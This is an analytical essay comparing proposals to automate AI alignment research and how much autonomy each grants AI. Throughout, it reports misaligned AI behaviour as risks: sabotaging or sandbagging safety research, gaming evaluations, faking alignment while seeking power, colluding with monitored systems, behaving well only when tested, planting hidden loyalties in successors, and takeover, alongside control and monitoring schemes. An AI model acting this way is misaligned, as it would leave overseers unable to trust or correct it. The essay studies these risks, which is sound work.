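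*When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, suggests that models may also acquire taste, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. To look for evidence, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. At each moment, the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Anthropic showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model from November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and its best from April 2026 won 64%.

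The improvement is informative, but Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so 51% does not mean the model had matched them. The test also covers only the next step in a session, which is a much smaller decision than choosing a problem to work on for a year.

Anthropic argues that taste may not be essential. It says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that breakthroughs arrive years apart. This argument is more convincing for AI research in general than for alignment. Anthropic said in its April 2026 statement that alignment research often involves much fuzzier problems than research on making AI more capable.

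### What people would still have to do

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, is more cautious. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from an internal document, he agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned and calls automating alignment research "a very good plan". But he thinks developers have not yet faced the problems that would make alignment hard. When models have misbehaved so far, people have usually been able to see that something was wrong and check whether a fix worked.

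Hubinger still worries most about training that rewards success at long tasks in the outside world, such as running a business. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so the training may favour agents that seek power and pretend to be aligned to protect their goals. Two years earlier, he had put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He does not apply the argument to automated researchers, but Leike hoped in 2023 to reduce this kind of danger by rewarding short steps.

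Hubinger gives four reasons why people must keep working on the hard problems themselves. Automation is gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when those problems arise. The automated researcher needs to be aligned, which may mean solving some of the hard problems first. People who have never worked on a problem will not know what kind of researcher to build for it, or how to tell whether that researcher is doing well. An automated researcher might also need more time than a company racing its competitors can give it.

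The point about expertise matters most for Leike's plan. He says people will be able to check a human-level automated researcher because alignment is "our domain of expertise after all". That may well be true at first, but it will stay true only if enough people keep doing the research, and under his plan they will have less and less of it to do.

Hubinger sees control as a second layer of defence if alignment is not solved in time. Safeguards that make sabotage very difficult could let a company get useful alignment research even from a fairly misaligned model, at least up to some level of ability. According to a 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers who are unsure about a model at best lose the benefit of their best tools because they cannot trust them. At worst, they trust a model that sabotages their work and never notice.

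### Anthropic's official position in 2026

Anthropic's statements now resemble Leike's post. In April 2026 the company wrote that the "sheer volume of ideas" might compensate for a lack of taste, and that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from thinking of ideas to evaluating them. It published this alongside an experiment with nine copies of Claude. People chose the problem and the measure of success, and gave each copy a slightly different, deliberately vague starting point. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments, analysed the results and decided what to try next. Each had a sandbox, storage for its code, and access to a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its methods.

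Anthropic set two conditions for any use of automated alignment researchers. The researchers must not be able to tamper with the evaluations, and people must inspect both their results and their methods. Reading a final report would not meet the second condition, because the inspectors would have to look at how each result came about.

In August Anthropic went further, writing that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors". Its reason is that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In the accompanying experiment, a monitoring agent rather than a person read every method before Claude ran it. Anthropic does not say who would approve the training of a real successor, or whether people would still inspect every method.

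*When AI builds itself*, published between these two statements, describes several possible futures. In one of them, AI does most of the development but people still set the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic also considers a future in which AI designs and trains its own successors without people. In these forecasts, Anthropic does not say which permissions it would grant. Fortune reported that the company was also urging an industry-wide pause in AI development.

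### Google DeepMind's view of automation

Google DeepMind set out its plan in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which Shah and colleagues think could plausibly exist by 2030. Google (2025) announced the paper as "our views", so it represents the company's position more clearly than a researcher's own post.

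Shah and colleagues distinguish their approach from OpenAI's. They agree that developers should automate alignment research when they can, but see this as a way to speed up the research, not as the main goal. Their approach "may involve AI taking on more tasks involved in AI safety", but producing an AI safety researcher is not its primary aim. They say developers could specialise the approach for that purpose.

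They expect to need this help because AI progress might speed itself up. The paper illustrates this with a model from economics, in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is the research effort that goes into improving it:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling its efficiency doubles the effort, so *I* = *cA* for some constant *c*. Substituting this gives:

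growth rate of *A* = θ × *c*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

Growth runs away if the ratio λ/β is above 1, because every improvement makes the next one come faster, and slows down if the ratio is below 1. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimated ratio is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The evidence is too weak to settle the matter, and Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for.

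They point out that the model is too optimistic about growth because it ignores the computing power needed for experiments, and too pessimistic because it assumes that the stock of computers never increases. Leaving out experiments also matters for how much an AI should be allowed to do. If progress depends on running experiments as well as thinking of them, an AI that only answers questions would speed up research less than the model suggests. The paper does not draw that conclusion.

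In the near term, Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up parts of research, such as implementing experiments and creating datasets. Because the same skills help with safety and with making AI more capable, they expect both to accelerate at roughly similar rates. If AI helps capabilities research much more, developers may need to invest more in applying it to safety. They leave the details to future work.

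Like Leike, the paper relies on continuity, but it defines the term more carefully, as the expectation that AI's abilities will grow smoothly as researchers put in more computing power and effort. Automated research could supply years' worth of effort in a short time, so progress that is smooth in this sense could still be sudden in calendar time. Leike also warns that there may not be much time. A gradual series of models helps people improve their safeguards only if they have time to study each one, or if AI does much of the studying for them.

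### Whether an untrusted researcher is useful

Shah and colleagues describe full automation as a later possibility. They expect that if anyone ever develops superintelligence, automated researchers may already have made human ones obsolete. Safety would then depend on "bootstrapping", in which each aligned generation of AI designs and aligns the next.

They think only a well-aligned model can do this properly. Monitoring and access limits might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they cannot make it do its best work. Such a model could do mediocre research or quietly sabotage the next generation of models, and people might struggle to tell because the research would be new and hard to verify.

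Hubinger is more hopeful about getting useful research from a misaligned model under control. The two views are compatible for small, checkable tasks. If a misaligned agent speeds up some code and tests confirm that the code still works, the agent's motives matter less. The views conflict over the work for which both companies most want an automated researcher, which is finding new ways to align more capable systems. A disappointing result there could mean that the problem is hard or that the agent held back.

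### Tools with limited access

DeepMind gives more detail than Anthropic about the limits it might place on agents. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system like an employee who might turn against the company. It would have its own identity and access rights, limited to what its task required, and the company would log its activity, watch for unusual behaviour and run its code in a sandbox. They suggest a coding agent could read the internet but write only to a short list of approved sites. Human engineers do too many different things to work under this rule, but it might be workable for an AI with a narrower job. They describe these security ideas as particularly tentative.

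The paper also proposes "bounded autonomy", which means building AI systems more like tools or services than free-ranging agents. They would carry out well-defined tasks at a person's command, using a fixed set of resources. Shah and colleagues argue that this gives up little of value, because work such as finding cures for diseases requires deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. They compare such a system to a self-driving car, which does all the driving while the passenger chooses the destination and can tell it to stop.

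This argument favours restraint in how freely AI acts, a question on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans offer little argument. It does not support limiting AI to answering questions, since a tool can still run code and carry out experiments. It is also in tension with the paper's own concern about speed. If AI research accelerates sharply, safety work could fall behind while AI systems wait for a person to issue each command. Shah and colleagues accept that human involvement adds some overhead, but they do not estimate how much it would add in an accelerating research programme, where it would matter most.

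Developers might want to remove texts that predict AI disasters from a model's training data, in case the model learns to behave as the texts predict. Because this could also make the model worse at alignment research, one passage proposes training a separate version for that work, with stronger safeguards.

### DeepMind's 2026 update

By July 2026 DeepMind's safety team was preparing more directly for automated research. Shah and Farquhar still recommend the 2025 paper as the best statement of their overall vision. The team used to avoid work on the current needs of Gemini, Google's main AI model, partly because it thought today's models were poor guides to future risks. It now thinks today's models are probably similar enough to systems that could substantially accelerate AI research that progress on current models would carry over to those systems. It also wants to be ready if Gemini models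 soon drive AI research themselves.

The team has helped build monitoring for agents that Google uses internally and has published a separate plan for controlling them. It has also developed agents that compare two versions of a model and quickly show researchers how a safety technique has changed the model's behaviour. The researchers choose the technique and use the feedback. Shah and Farquhar do not announce a plan for an automated alignment researcher.

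They do report a finding that bears on every plan in which people check an AI's work. Evidence supplied by an AI helped human raters a lot when they checked facts in AI output, but also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. Checking facts is much simpler than judging alignment research, so the effect may not be the same size there. But a company that asks people to inspect an agent's methods should test whether the agent's explanations help them find mistakes or just make them more confident.

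### How much each plan permits

The table uses the scale from 0 (answers only) to 5 (runs the programme). Anthropic's two statements from April and August 2026 share a row because they describe similar permissions.

| Statement | Whose position | Highest level clearly described | Stated limits | Case for acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Company | Not stated | Not stated | Not needed |
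| *The Checklist*, 2024 | Bowman's own | 4 | No full access to company code and infrastructure | Implied |
| Hubinger, 2025 | His own | Not stated | Safeguards against sabotage | Absent |
| Leike, 2026 | His own | 4 | People read and understand the work | Implied |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Company | 4 | Tamper-proof tests, human inspection | Implied |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Company | 2 in the near term, 5 as a later possibility | Limited tools, data and internet access | Implied |
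| Shah and Farquhar, 2026 | Safety team | Not stated | Monitoring of internal agents | Absent |

Anthropic's statements include no general rule on internet access and no maximum size for the training runs that an automated researcher may start. DeepMind suggests read-only internet access for coding agents but doesn't set a maximum size for training runs either.

Bowman's level is partly inferred from the work he leaves to people, mainly judging how the research is going. Leike's plan could move towards level 5, since people who trust a model's research more than their own have little reason to overrule it, but he does not say that they would give up the final decision. DeepMind's entry has two parts because the paper describes near-term help with experiments in some detail but mentions the replacement of human researchers only as a possibility before superintelligence.

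Anthropic comes closest to making a case for letting the AI act rather than only answer questions. It says that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor research taste, and a system that only answers questions could not run those experiments itself. It also found that agents did much worse when people prescribed the order of their work than when the agents could plan it themselves. But both groups in that comparison were agents. Anthropic has not published a comparison with people who run the experiments themselves on the advice of an equally capable model, so its results cannot show how much of the benefit comes from letting the AI act.

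## Independent proposals for handing safety work to AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect people to supervise automated researchers for now, but their plans give little detail on how anyone would decide to stop supervising them. Four researchers writing in their own names have examined that decision more closely. The most cautious would have AI take over routine safety testing first, while the boldest would have it make the strategic decisions too.

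### Starting with routine work

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, argues that existing models can already take over parts of safety work and that developers should start now. Hobbhahn works at the safety lab Apollo Research but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. In the simplest version of the idea, which he calls a bad plan, a company builds an AI as good as its best researchers and tells it to "do alignment research". The company would be giving a lot of power to a system it has no particular reason to trust. The instruction is also too vague, and the AI's plans could be too complicated to judge unless people had worked out beforehand what a good one looks like.

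He would start with jobs that people already know how to do. In "pipeline automation", AI carries out a procedure that people designed. In "research automation", it also comes up with the ideas and tests them.

Testing new models for bad behaviour is a good candidate for a pipeline. Researchers have used language models to write simple test questions since 2022. Hobbhahn wants agents to build whole simulated environments in which a model could misbehave, while people decide which dangers to test for. He imagines a million such scenarios on a server, with a "colony" of agents improving them around the clock. Later, the agents would also decide which dangers to test for.

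Another pipeline would turn each new model into a monitor for other AI systems. Before the model arrives, researchers prepare tests of whether it hides its abilities and whether it would collude with the systems it would monitor. If it passes, they can put it to work straight away. A model that recognises a test can fake good behaviour, so researchers need a way to measure that awareness before they rely on the other results.

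Research automation would arrive in stages. Agents would first handle well-defined projects lasting half an hour, then four hours, then vaguer projects of a working day or more. In the final stage they would work for months, make almost all the decisions and have ideas as good as a top researcher's. Hobbhahn doubted in 2025 that models could do much of this yet, and he expected uneven progress even within one subject. In interpretability, the study of how models work internally, an agent could soon try a different mathematical function at one step of an existing method. Inventing a new kind of interpretability would be much harder, partly because researchers have struggled for about five years to work out how to evaluate one.

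People would write up projects for the agents, steer the agents and check the results. They might have to choose among thousands of proposals with little time for each, and the systems producing the proposals might be gaming whatever measure people used. Hobbhahn therefore wants researchers to prepare measures that are hard to game, and to set aside time to work out how a particular model might be gaming them.

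He also suggests tying funding to results. A small organisation would get $2.5 million to automate one safety method. Of that, $400,000 would pay for a final series of runs, each costing about twice as much as the last, from $6,300 up to $200,000. If the method improved predictably with spending, the funder would pay for larger runs. If it didn't, the organisation would close or try again. This rule makes sense for a monitor, since people can count how many planted misdeeds it catches. It would be much harder to apply to a search for new alignment ideas, because nobody has a numerical measure of how good those are.

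One reader objected that automating experiments before anyone has sound theoretical foundations could start a cycle of AI improving itself, without a framework likely to hold up for superintelligence. The reader was particularly worried about automated interpretability. Hobbhahn wants developers to use each new system for defence before using it to build more powerful AI, but this helps with the problem only if they are willing to wait.

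Hobbhahn briefly gives a reason for letting AI act. He thinks many small experiments are waiting mainly for someone to carry them out, and that monitoring could improve a lot "with almost zero novel insights just from much better execution". An AI that only gave advice would not supply that labour. This argument covers routine experiments, but he only implies a justification for the months-long projects at the end of his scale. Those projects depend much more on the AI's ideas, which an answer-only system could also offer.

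### Matching the best human researchers

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, aims higher, for AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls such a system an "alignment MVP", after Leike's "minimal viable product". Carlsmith reasons that if people could align superintelligence unaided, they could also build this weaker system and use it to align superintelligence faster. The system might also succeed where unaided people would fail. If it failed too, the remaining options would include never building superintelligence, or emulating human brains on computers so that something like human researchers could work at computer speed.

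Carlsmith, a philosopher, spends most of the essay on the risk that people might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. He sets scheming aside at first because even an AI with no hidden aims can flatter its reviewers, cheat on a test or produce work that nobody knows how to evaluate.

#### Judging the work and judging where it came from

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how it was produced. Someone checking a string theory textbook for accuracy can work through the physics, which is output-focused, or look into the authors' reputations and the peer review, which is process-focused. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective might believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi would be very weak evidence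 if Bob were superintelligent, because he probably could have invented it.

Researchers reviewing a colleague's work usually have good grounds for thinking that the colleague is trying to get things right, so they only have to look for honest mistakes. They have weaker grounds for thinking this about an AI, so they have to examine its output more carefully, even if it looks just as good.

AI can help examine the output, for instance by splitting a question into smaller parts or debating it in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. He thinks a large team of average online gig workers would struggle to assess a new piece of string theory, even if they could listen to AI systems argue about it. But the target here is research at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier to check than superhuman research.

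When people can't judge a model's answers directly, they need evidence about the process that produced them. For example, if they can judge answers to easy and medium physics problems but not to hard ones, they can train the model only on easy problems and test it on medium ones. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on hard ones. They might also look inside the model for signs of deception. A scheming model could make the test misleading by behaving well on every problem that people can check, and perhaps it could also hide the signs of deception.

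#### Why experiments are easier to automate than arguments

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, including much of the work on making AI more capable, they only need to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but they can settle many disagreements with more experiments or mathematics. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it.

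Conceptual research differs from normal science in how people check the work, not in how profound it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future do count. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging normal science but a weak record with conceptual research, where experts disagree for a very long time.

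A lot of alignment research is normal science, and in some ways unusually easy. Researchers can inspect and change every part of a model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, and many experiments take little computing power. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as working out how future AI might go wrong, or making the overall case that a system is safe to use. Carlsmith gives Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan as an example. He expects conceptual work to matter on the way to safe superintelligence, so a plan that automated only experiments would be incomplete.

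Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could run Leike's test with planted flaws on philosophical arguments. To study forecasting, they could train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it to predict what happened next. Carlsmith also suggests building a simulated civilisation, so that people could check predictions about its future by running the simulation forward.

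These experiments would be useful, but each relies on somebody knowing the answer, and conceptual alignment research is difficult because nobody does. A method that helps physicists with string theory may not help anyone decide whether a safety case omits a danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experiments are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research. He also says that the safety case for the automated researcher is partly conceptual. People would have to judge that case before they had the tools the researcher was supposed to help them build. He is "cautiously optimistic" that they could do so without major conceptual advances.

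Commercial pressure might help, since companies also want AI to do biology and other work that is hard to score. But Carlsmith worries that this help could come too late, after companies have automated AI research. Mistakes in alignment may also be harder to recover from. A company can redo an ordinary training run ruined by a cheating model, but it may not get another chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

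#### If the researcher might be scheming

Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems capable of alignment research may not be schemers. Individual systems could work on limited, short-term tasks even though the field has a long-term aim, much as Leike proposed in 2023. If these systems did scheme by default, researchers might be able to detect and prevent it.

Carlsmith's last resort is to get useful research out of an AI that people suspect of scheming. They would need to check its work well enough to catch sabotage, stop it from deliberately underperforming, and deny it chances to escape or manipulate them. He finds this option frightening and would use it only long enough to produce AI that people can trust. If people could not trust the evidence about how the AI worked, they would have to rely more on judging its output. That is easier for experimental work than for conceptual work, so he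 is again more hopeful about experimental work.

#### Whether research that needs people is automated

Carlsmith distinguishes his target from a "hand-off", the point where people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. One reader objected that a process that still needs people isn't really automated, and that it could not turn large amounts of computing power into large amounts of research very quickly, which is Carlsmith's reason for wanting automation. The reader also saw a contradiction in asking an AI to do every cognitive task while hoping that it would need only short-term aims, since one of those tasks is making sure that all the pieces add up to a workable plan.

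Carlsmith replied that people could review the work as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem, so that the research never has to wait for them. He thought this could still speed up research radically. He also said that judging a long-term plan doesn't require long-term aims, since someone could judge one in five minutes in exchange for a piece of candy. But he let readers assume an AI that makes and follows long-term plans and is ready for hand-off, because he thought most of his analysis applied either way.

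The reply addresses the waiting but not the amount of checking. Suppose the agents finish 200 experiments a week, each building on earlier ones, and people have time to review 20. Nine-tenths of the research then goes unreviewed, and by the time someone finds a serious mistake, dozens of later experiments may depend on it. Reviewers can manage only if they know which results matter most, or if the agents can trace and redo everything a mistake affected. Otherwise the company has to slow the research down or accept that people are no longer really checking it. Accepting that is close to the hand-off that Carlsmith wanted to treat separately.

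Carlsmith only implies a justification for letting AI act. He argues at length that human researchers are too slow and too few, and notes that alignment experiments can run at computer speed, which would be a good reason to let AI run them. He doesn't ask how much a system that only answers questions could do, although he suggests that non-agentic AI systems could do some kinds of alignment research.

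### Replacing human safety researchers

Josh Clymer, a safety researcher, wrote in 2025 that his goal was to put himself out of a job. He calls replacing human researchers with AI "passing the buck", which has happened once AI agents do most of a company's internal research on AI software and human oversight makes little difference to safety. Carlsmith notes that Clymer's milestone, an AI that people trust to replace human researchers, differs slightly from an alignment MVP, which might still depend on human oversight to be safe.

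A company could hand safety work over to AI without deciding to. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day while a person still has to approve each deployment. That is 40,000 hours of work, as much as 5,000 people do in an eight-hour day. One person could not review that much, so the approval would be a formality, and nobody would know if the agents were faking safety results.

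#### What the AI would take on

Clymer uses the term "deferred task" for the work that people hand over to AI, and describes three versions. A company could ask an AI to do everything that remains to make superintelligence safe. It could ask the AI only to build a more capable successor that people can trust at least as much, which would then build its own successor. Or it could ask an AI whether to trust that same AI with either of these jobs. Clymer compares these choices to those of a chief executive who needs someone to run a project and could hire a manager, hire a recruiter to find one, or ask a reliable friend whether that friend would be right for the job.

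Clymer expects the adviser to run experiments before it answers, although the design appears to be answer-only. If the company has already decided to do whatever the adviser recommends, one answer could move the AI from level 0 to level 5. A power-seeking AI would also have a reason to recommend itself. Clymer prefers to combine the strategies, and wants people to understand the task they defer to AI well enough to know what a good adviser should consider.

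#### When it would be safer than human oversight

Clymer asks whether handing safety work to AI ("passing the buck") is safer than keeping human oversight, and does not require it to be absolutely safe. The handover is safer if the AI is more capable and more trustworthy than the people it replaces in every respect that matters for the task. Researchers could test the AI's capability by working with it for several months. They could also remove all 2024 safety research from its training data and see whether it could rediscover the results.

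Trust is harder to establish, and he offers several arguments that a company could combine. One is that people are not especially well aligned with society either, so the AI need not be perfectly aligned. Another is that if the AI isn't faking good behaviour at the start, it would be odd for it to change suddenly when the deferred task begins. He also argues that behaving safely includes trying to stay safe, so the agents would watch one another for signs of drifting goals.

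This argument has to hold at every step of a long task, and small risks accumulate. If, hypothetically, each new generation had a 99% chance of being as safe as the one before, the chance of no lapse would be about 82% over 20 generations and about 61% over 50. Clymer's comparison with people helps here, because human organisations also drift, but it doesn't show whether they or AIs would drift faster.

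Clymer's second argument doesn't depend on the agents being aligned. A company could set them up to check one another so that none could misbehave without the cooperation of many others. He compares this to a dictator who stays in power because his opponents can't coordinate, even though nearly everyone wants him gone. The agents would keep testing whether the checks worked. He admits that this arrangement is precarious and would much rather rely on alignment.

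He also considers having AI research whether to pass the buck while people can still supervise the work. Agents that imitate particular safety researchers could run thousands of experiments, equivalent to several years of human work, and then recommend a decision. People would read samples of the logs and ask whether the agents had considered a given objection or tested a given assumption. If the agents had imitated the researchers faithfully, more human research would be unlikely to change the answer. Sampling works well for questions that reviewers think to ask, but it is less likely to reveal a consideration that neither they nor the agents thought of.

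The last argument is about incentives. A company could promise its agents a share of the benefits of AI, or pay them for catching other agents' misbehaviour. Clymer sees many pitfalls in this and treats it as an extra layer of defence.

Clymer argues that AI should make decisions that people now make. If the AI were more capable and more trustworthy in every relevant way, requiring a person to approve its advice could only add delay and mistakes. The same reasoning counts against a design in which the AI only answers questions. But the argument depends entirely on those two conditions, and he describes ways to gather evidence for them without showing that any system meets them. He doesn't compare speed, only whether handing these decisions to AI reduces the risks from the company's own AI. In 2025 he expected that developers could make a strong case for doing so within a couple of years if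 they had to.

### Full deference

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes the broadest handover of these proposals. Ryan Greenblatt wrote it at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it might be misaligned. He defines deference as having AI do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, handle outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. Outside dangers include rival AI projects, hostile governments and terrorists with bioweapons, so the job is much broader than alignment research.

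Under full deference, people trust the AI with everything and have no control over it, meaning they would be in serious trouble if it turned out to be power-seeking. Partial deference comes in degrees. For example, people might rely on AI for research they cannot check, but do the strategy themselves and keep some safeguards against sabotage. Greenblatt expects this task-by-task trust to matter well before full deference.

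He wants the AI to remain corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from a particular group of people or a human institution, and he wants people to keep making the decisions about humanity's long-term future. People would have this authority only as long as the AI kept respecting it, because they could no longer enforce it.

#### A basin that corrects mistakes

Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a range of starting points from which each generation of AI makes the next one better aligned, wiser and more competent. Mistakes would then shrink over time, so the AI would not need to be perfect at the start.

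A simple model, which is not Greenblatt's, shows what this requires. Let *e* be the amount of misalignment in one generation, *r* the share of it that passes to the next, and *d* the new misalignment that comes with greater capability:

next generation's misalignment = *r* × *e* + *d*

If *e* starts at 10, *d* is 1 and *r* is 0.5, *e* falls to 6, 4 and 3 over the next three generations and settles towards 2. If *r* is 1.2 instead, *e* rises to 13, 16.6 and 20.9 and keeps growing. In Greenblatt's picture, *r* depends on how good the AI already is, so a poor first system could start outside the basin and get worse.

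Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach. The AI would have to improve its successors' judgement on questions whose answers people cannot check, and perhaps the AI can't reliably check either. The plan therefore depends on the kind of research that Carlsmith expects to be hardest to evaluate. Greenblatt suggests requiring the first AI to match the top human experts in ability and judgement, and to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of work.

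#### Why defer to a weaker AI

Greenblatt would hand safety work over to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. He thinks more capable systems are more likely to be schemers, and harder to oversee even if they aren't. A weaker AI is also easier to control before the handover, and people would have a better chance of recovering if they had trusted it by mistake, though he doesn't put much hope in recovery.

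Greenblatt argues that a smarter AI would not get the work done much sooner, because the slow part comes before deference, when people spend months making sure that the AI is safe to trust. If that takes three months and the remaining work would take people ten months, an AI 20 times as fast as people would finish in half a month, and one 500 times as fast in less than a day. The smarter AI would save only about two weeks out of three and a half months.

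That result depends on how much work is left. If the work would take people ten years, the slower AI needs six months and the faster one about a week, so the faster one saves almost six months. Greenblatt also answers that, in this case, the first AI can decide for itself whether to build a smarter one and defer to it, and can study the question for much longer than people could.

There may also be no suitable weak AI. Deference involves judgement in areas with very little data, so it might require AI that learns from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. An AI that learned that efficiently and trained on far more data than any person sees could quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt tentatively thinks deference does not require such efficient learning, but he calls the question unclear.

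#### The 90% estimate

Greenblatt gives the AI a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks if deference gets a good start and the AI has a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as one month. The AI would need the lead because it would spend some of its effort on staying in the basin while rivals put all of theirs into capability. If it split its effort equally between the two, progress that took a rival two weeks would take the AI four, using up two weeks of its lead. It might also gain time, for instance by negotiating with rivals or persuading governments to slow them down.

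The figure is the chance of success after a good start, not the chance that the whole plan works. If the chance of a good start were 50%, a 90% chance afterwards would give 45% overall. Greenblatt mostly assumes that researchers have already dealt with scheming, which he says is a large part of the difficulty. He also sets aside outsiders tampering with the AI's training, and AI that behaves differently because it notices a test. A good start means something close to being in the basin, which he defines by whether the AI would handle the situation well. The estimate is therefore more informative about how little lead time a good AI would need than about how likely people are to get one.

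Assuming that the AI isn't scheming, meaning deliberately misleading people, makes the post easier to follow because it separates two problems. If the AI isn't scheming, people can build tests of its judgement, improve it, and check that the improvement carries over to new kinds of work. If it is scheming, good results on those tests could mean very little.

Greenblatt bases his case for deference on competition and time. As AI becomes more capable, he argues, projects that insist on human decisions will fall behind, and eventually people will not be able to control the AI anyway. If people are in a great hurry and cannot get more time, he considers full deference "likely our best available strategy", though he says he will not argue for that claim in the post. He also says that rushed deference carries huge risks and that gaining more time would be much better. He only outlines his case,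 and it is much weaker if competitors can agree to slow down. Such an agreement would not affect Clymer's comparison between AI and human judgement.

### Who does what

Full deference gives the AI more than level 5 requires, since it also covers dangers outside the research programme.

| Proposal | Runs code | Starts training | Chooses experiments | Judges results | Highest level | Case for acting |
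|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | AI | AI, for some methods | People at first, later AI | People, with AI-resistant measures | 4 | Argued for routine experiments, otherwise implied |
| Carlsmith | AI | Not stated | AI | AI and people | 4 | Implied |
| Clymer | AI | AI | AI | AI | 5 | Argued, if his conditions hold |
| Greenblatt, partial deference | AI | Depends on the task | AI, on tasks handed over | AI or people, depending on the task | Depends on the task | Argued in outline |
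| Greenblatt, full deference | AI | AI | AI | AI | 5 | Argued in outline |

Hobbhahn's entry for training is based on his suggestion that agents could soon vary how developers fine-tune a monitor. Carlsmith's level is based on his aim of automating every cognitive task and his description of a process that runs by itself while people review it. Neither limits the size of training runs or sets a rule on internet access.

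### The AI 2040 roadmap

Greenblatt helped develop the idea further in *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario about how the world could handle the arrival of superintelligence. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo among the scenario's other authors. Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap, a supplement they describe as a very rough draft, covers a worse situation than the main scenario. In this "Plan C", a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and governments do not hold them back.

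In the roadmap, the company first prepares until AI roughly triples the productivity of AI research labour. It then uses AI heavily for safety work, with safeguards in case the AI is scheming. Once its systems have the minimum capability for a hand-off, it stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy. Then it hands over to the AI, leaving it some of the lead to use.

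Safety research would probably speed up less than AI research as a whole, because it is harder to check. Greenblatt roughly estimates the safety speed-up as the overall speed-up raised to the power of 0.6. A threefold speed-up in AI research would then speed up safety research about 1.9 times, and a fifteenfold speed-up about 5 times. The gap widens as AI improves, which is one reason to pause before the hand-off instead of trying to keep up.

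The roadmap gives scheming much more attention than the February post does. The greatest fear is that AI would plant hidden loyalties in its successors, and the second is that it would sabotage safety research. Researchers would test their safeguards by having AI try to defeat them. They would also create models that scheme, or behave somewhat like schemers, and look for methods that stop them. The roadmap acknowledges that these methods might not work on a real schemer. It also considers a desperate situation in which researchers would drop the safeguards early and hope the AI isn't scheming, to leave more time for preparing the hand-off.

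Greenblatt and Larsen also write that if alignment looked too hard, the company could decide not to hand over and instead work only on safety while competitors overtook it, or put its effort into emulating human brains. They doubt that companies would follow the plan. They expect companies to increase capabilities too quickly and put off a deliberate hand-off because they want to stay involved, until people can no longer keep up and the AI is in charge by default. They write that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan.

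The main scenario, Plan A, allows much more time. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan starts with strong safeguards and then develops honest, cooperative AI at the level of top human experts. Vast numbers of these systems would do alignment research and look for designs that people can understand better or even prove safe. If they failed, the pause in AI development could continue indefinitely. This is closer to Carlsmith's target than to a rushed hand-off, and it removes the time pressure that Greenblatt's February argument depends on.

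More time would not necessarily give AI good judgement about questions whose answers nobody can check. One of the *AI 2040* authors conceded in a discussion that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very difficult, and wished they had thought and written about it more carefully. In Plan A, they hope people will make progress on this over many years of working with roughly human-level AI, but Kokotajlo does not expect anyone to solve these problems in time.

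## Proposals that keep AI limited to answering

Two proposals would have AI help with safety research only by answering questions, whereas full deference would put AI in charge of that research and much else. Both give lengthy arguments for this limit. One would have a language model predict what human researchers would write. The other involves building a new kind of system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

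### Asking a model what researchers would write

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and four co-authors set out the first proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023). Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. Hubinger and his colleagues argue that the model needs some picture of the world that produced the text, including the people who wrote it, to do this well. A prompt then works as evidence about that world. If the prompt is the opening of a research paper, a good predictor infers what sort of author would write it and continues accordingly.

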